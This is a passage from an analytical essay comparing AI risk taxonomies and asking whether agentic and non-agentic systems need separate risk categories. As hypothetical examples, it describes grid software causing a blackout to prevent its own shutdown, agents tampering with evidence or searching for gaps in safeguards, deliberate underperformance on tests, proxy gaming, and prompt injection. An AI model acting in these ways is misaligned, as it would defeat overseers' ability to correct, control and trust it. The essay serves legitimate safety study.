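Auditors and researchers have also tried to list and group the risks. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) reports at least 74 AI risk taxonomies. These often disagree because they group risks by different criteria.

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who introduced the idea of structural risk, divide risks into misuse, accidents and structure. They worry that looking only for misuse and accidents focuses attention on the last step before the harm rather than on the pressures that led people to take it. The category doesn't depend on the kind of AI system involved. A paperclip maximiser escaping its designers' control counts as an accident, and so does a route planner sending lorries over a weak bridge.

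*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) groups risks by four sources. Malicious use is intentional. An AI race is structural, because competition pushes companies or countries to deploy unsafe systems. Organisational risks are accidents that arise from complex systems and the people who run them, as at Chernobyl. Rogue AIs are an internal source of risk, because the AI itself is hard to control. This grouping separates the maximiser from the route planner more clearly than the term "accident" does.

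Hendrycks and colleagues recommend different remedies for each source of risk: restricting access to dangerous models to prevent malicious use, international coordination to slow a race, audits for organisations, and technical research for rogue AIs. But the rogue AI category covers both agents and simpler systems. It includes proxy gaming, in which a system pushes a flawed objective to an extreme. A program that searches for good designs can do this without any plans for the world, whereas seeking power requires something more like an agent.

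*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers a much narrower set of systems. They must outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They must also make and carry out plans based on a model of the world, and be strategically aware, meaning that the model represents fairly accurately what gaining and keeping power would achieve.

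A continent-wide blackout shows how these schemes differ. Suppose that AI software helps to run the electricity grid.

| Cause of the blackout | Misuse, accident or structure | Source of risk | Inside Carlsmith's restriction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A saboteur tells the software to cause it | Misuse | Malicious use | No |
| Staff skip a check and miss a fault | Accident | Organisational | No |
| Rival operators install untested software to keep up | Structure | AI race | No |
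| The software plans it to prevent its own shutdown | Accident | Rogue AI | Yes, if it is advanced enough |

The restriction lets Carlsmith make a detailed argument with six premises. The first is that people will be able to build such systems, and the last is that losing power to them would be an existential catastrophe. In 2021 he put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He says this isn't the only reason to worry about AI. His estimate leaves out the design tool, which doesn't carry out plans; the water network, which could poison a city without understanding power; and a model that only answers questions, even if it understands power very well. Someone who thought his estimate was far too high would still have to consider those dangers separately.

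Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, three categories that resemble Zwetsloot and Dafoe's. They classify active loss of control as a malfunction, alongside chatbots that invent legal cases. This is reasonable if a malfunction is anything the developers didn't intend, but the grouping gives little guidance on how to prevent either one. A lawyer can catch an invented case by looking it up, but checking may not work on an AI system that resists control, because it might tamper with the evidence.

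Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for the auditing firm Eticas, treat agentic AI as a separate category alongside others such as privacy, bias and security. They say the major regulations predate the widespread use of agents. Their categories are based partly on harm and partly on type of system, so an agent that emailed a patient's records to a stranger might belong under both privacy and agentic AI. This overlap isn't a problem for an auditor, who can test for both.

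The auditors also separate a risk from the mechanisms that produce it. For example, a language model can leak an email address that someone included in a conversation, or one that it memorised during training. The harm is the same, but leaks of conversation data get the worst score at a rate of 60%, while leaks of memorised data get it at 30% because the people affected by those may not know that the model has their data.

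Galdon Clavell and colleagues use published results for a version of GPT-4 to show why an average can mislead. Under ordinary conditions, the model leaked addresses from a conversation in 0% of trials. The rate was 51% when its instructions included one example of a leak and 84% when they included three. The average is 45%, but they grade the model on the 84% rate because an attacker would choose the instructions that worked best.

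*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also treats agents separately, but says that many of the risks it discusses aren't exclusive to them. One example is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI system reads. It may make a chatbot write something false, but it could make an agent run harmful code or send private files to a thief. The same attack can do much more damage through an agent, which may need its permissions limited as well as its text filtered.

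### The case that strong optimisation is the danger

These taxonomies do not settle whether systems that are not mind-like need their own category. One view is that they don't, because the danger comes from powerful optimisation, whatever system performs it. Bostrom's argument about search and Yudkowsky's account of optimisation processes both support this view.

Suppose one plan in 1,000 exploits a gap in the test used to score plans, and any such plan gets the highest score. A search that picks the highest-scoring plan will choose such a plan whenever it finds one.

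| Plans searched | Chance of choosing a plan that exploits the gap |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% |

The table applies equally to a paperclip maximiser and a harmless-looking tool that designs flood defences. The cause of failure in both is an incomplete test, and a more powerful search is more likely to find the flaw in it. A surprisingly good score is a warning sign, and the remedy is a better test, a more limited search or an independent check of the result. On these grounds, the two systems belong in the same category.

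This argument works well for bad plans, but it doesn't cover every danger. The program that started the flash crash did hardly any searching. Someone using a design tool to find a poison may have a scoring rule that matches exactly what he wants, so a better rule would make matters worse. The argument also barely covers what happens after the search. If an engineer rejects a bad flood plan, a tool that only proposes plans won't resist, but an agent with the goal of making the plan succeed may try to get around her.

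### The case that systems without agency fail differently

Carlsmith writes about agents, but he gives the best reason to separate them from other systems. He compares an AI that seeks power with a nuclear accident. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or to defeat the people cleaning it up, as a capable agent might.

How well safeguards work depends heavily on whether they are meant to stop an accident or an agent looking for a way out. Suppose a laboratory's computer system has 100 security gaps, and an accidental leak is equally likely to happen through any of them. Closing 99 gaps reduces the risk of an accidental leak by 99%, but an agent looking for a way out may still find and use the remaining gap.

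In a clear case, the separation holds on all three tests. A power-seeking agent causes harm because of its goal, while the water network causes harm because its parts all miss the same problem. The agent may show signs of concealment or deliberately hide them, while the network's errors appear in chemical readings. Engineers can correct the network by changing one of its checkers, and it won't try to get around the change, but when they secure a system against the agent, they have to assume it will look for a way around their safeguards.

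People also look for gaps, and anyone trying to steal a design tool or trick a chatbot into revealing how to make a weapon will keep trying after one method fails. The important difference for security may therefore be whether there is an intelligent opponent, rather than whether that opponent is a person or an AI. Locks and limited permissions can help against both, though arresting a thief has no obvious equivalent for an AI.

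Systems without agency also fail in very different ways. The design tool, the water network and the flash crash have little in common except that no AI system was scheming, and their remedies range from controlling downloads to pausing a market. The argument gives good reason to treat power-seeking agents separately, but much less reason to put everything else in one category.

### The case that any line is a convenience

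A third view is that agency comes in degrees, so any line between agents and other systems is only a convenience. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four properties support this view, because a system can have a lot of one and little of another, which leaves no single scale on which to mark where agency begins. For example, a chatbot with web access can handle a far wider range of tasks than AlphaGo but may pursue them less reliably.

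The same system can also move back and forth between categories as its permissions change. A language model might explain a tax rule in the morning and file a return through the user's web browser in the afternoon. If a law imposed duties on every system that worked for more than an hour without approval, a company could avoid them by asking the user to click an approval button every 59 minutes.

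On this view, the results of the three tests are a matter of degree. As a system becomes more independent, its own choices contribute more to any harm, so its actions need monitoring as well as its answers. Limits on its permissions also become more important, though checks on accuracy are still needed. This fits Qi and colleagues' account of prompt injection, a familiar attack that becomes much worse when the system can act.

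Even when a system's abilities improve gradually, there can be a point where the response to it should change. This may happen when the system becomes able to recognise a test and has a reason to do badly on it. Its test results could then become part of a deception instead of useful evidence, even if its abilities had improved only slightly. Nobody has shown that all systems reach such a point, or that it would come at the same level of ability for each.

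Lines drawn for convenience can also be useful, as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is, even though driving at 51 isn't a different kind of driving. Google's threshold for stealth and Anthropic's phrase "moderate capacity" both mark points on a gradual scale at which a company has to do more. The best place for a line depends on the precaution it triggers. A bank might require human approval as soon as its software can move money, even if the software is too simple to deceive anyone. It might also need to test a research assistant for hidden aims, even if the assistant can't move money.
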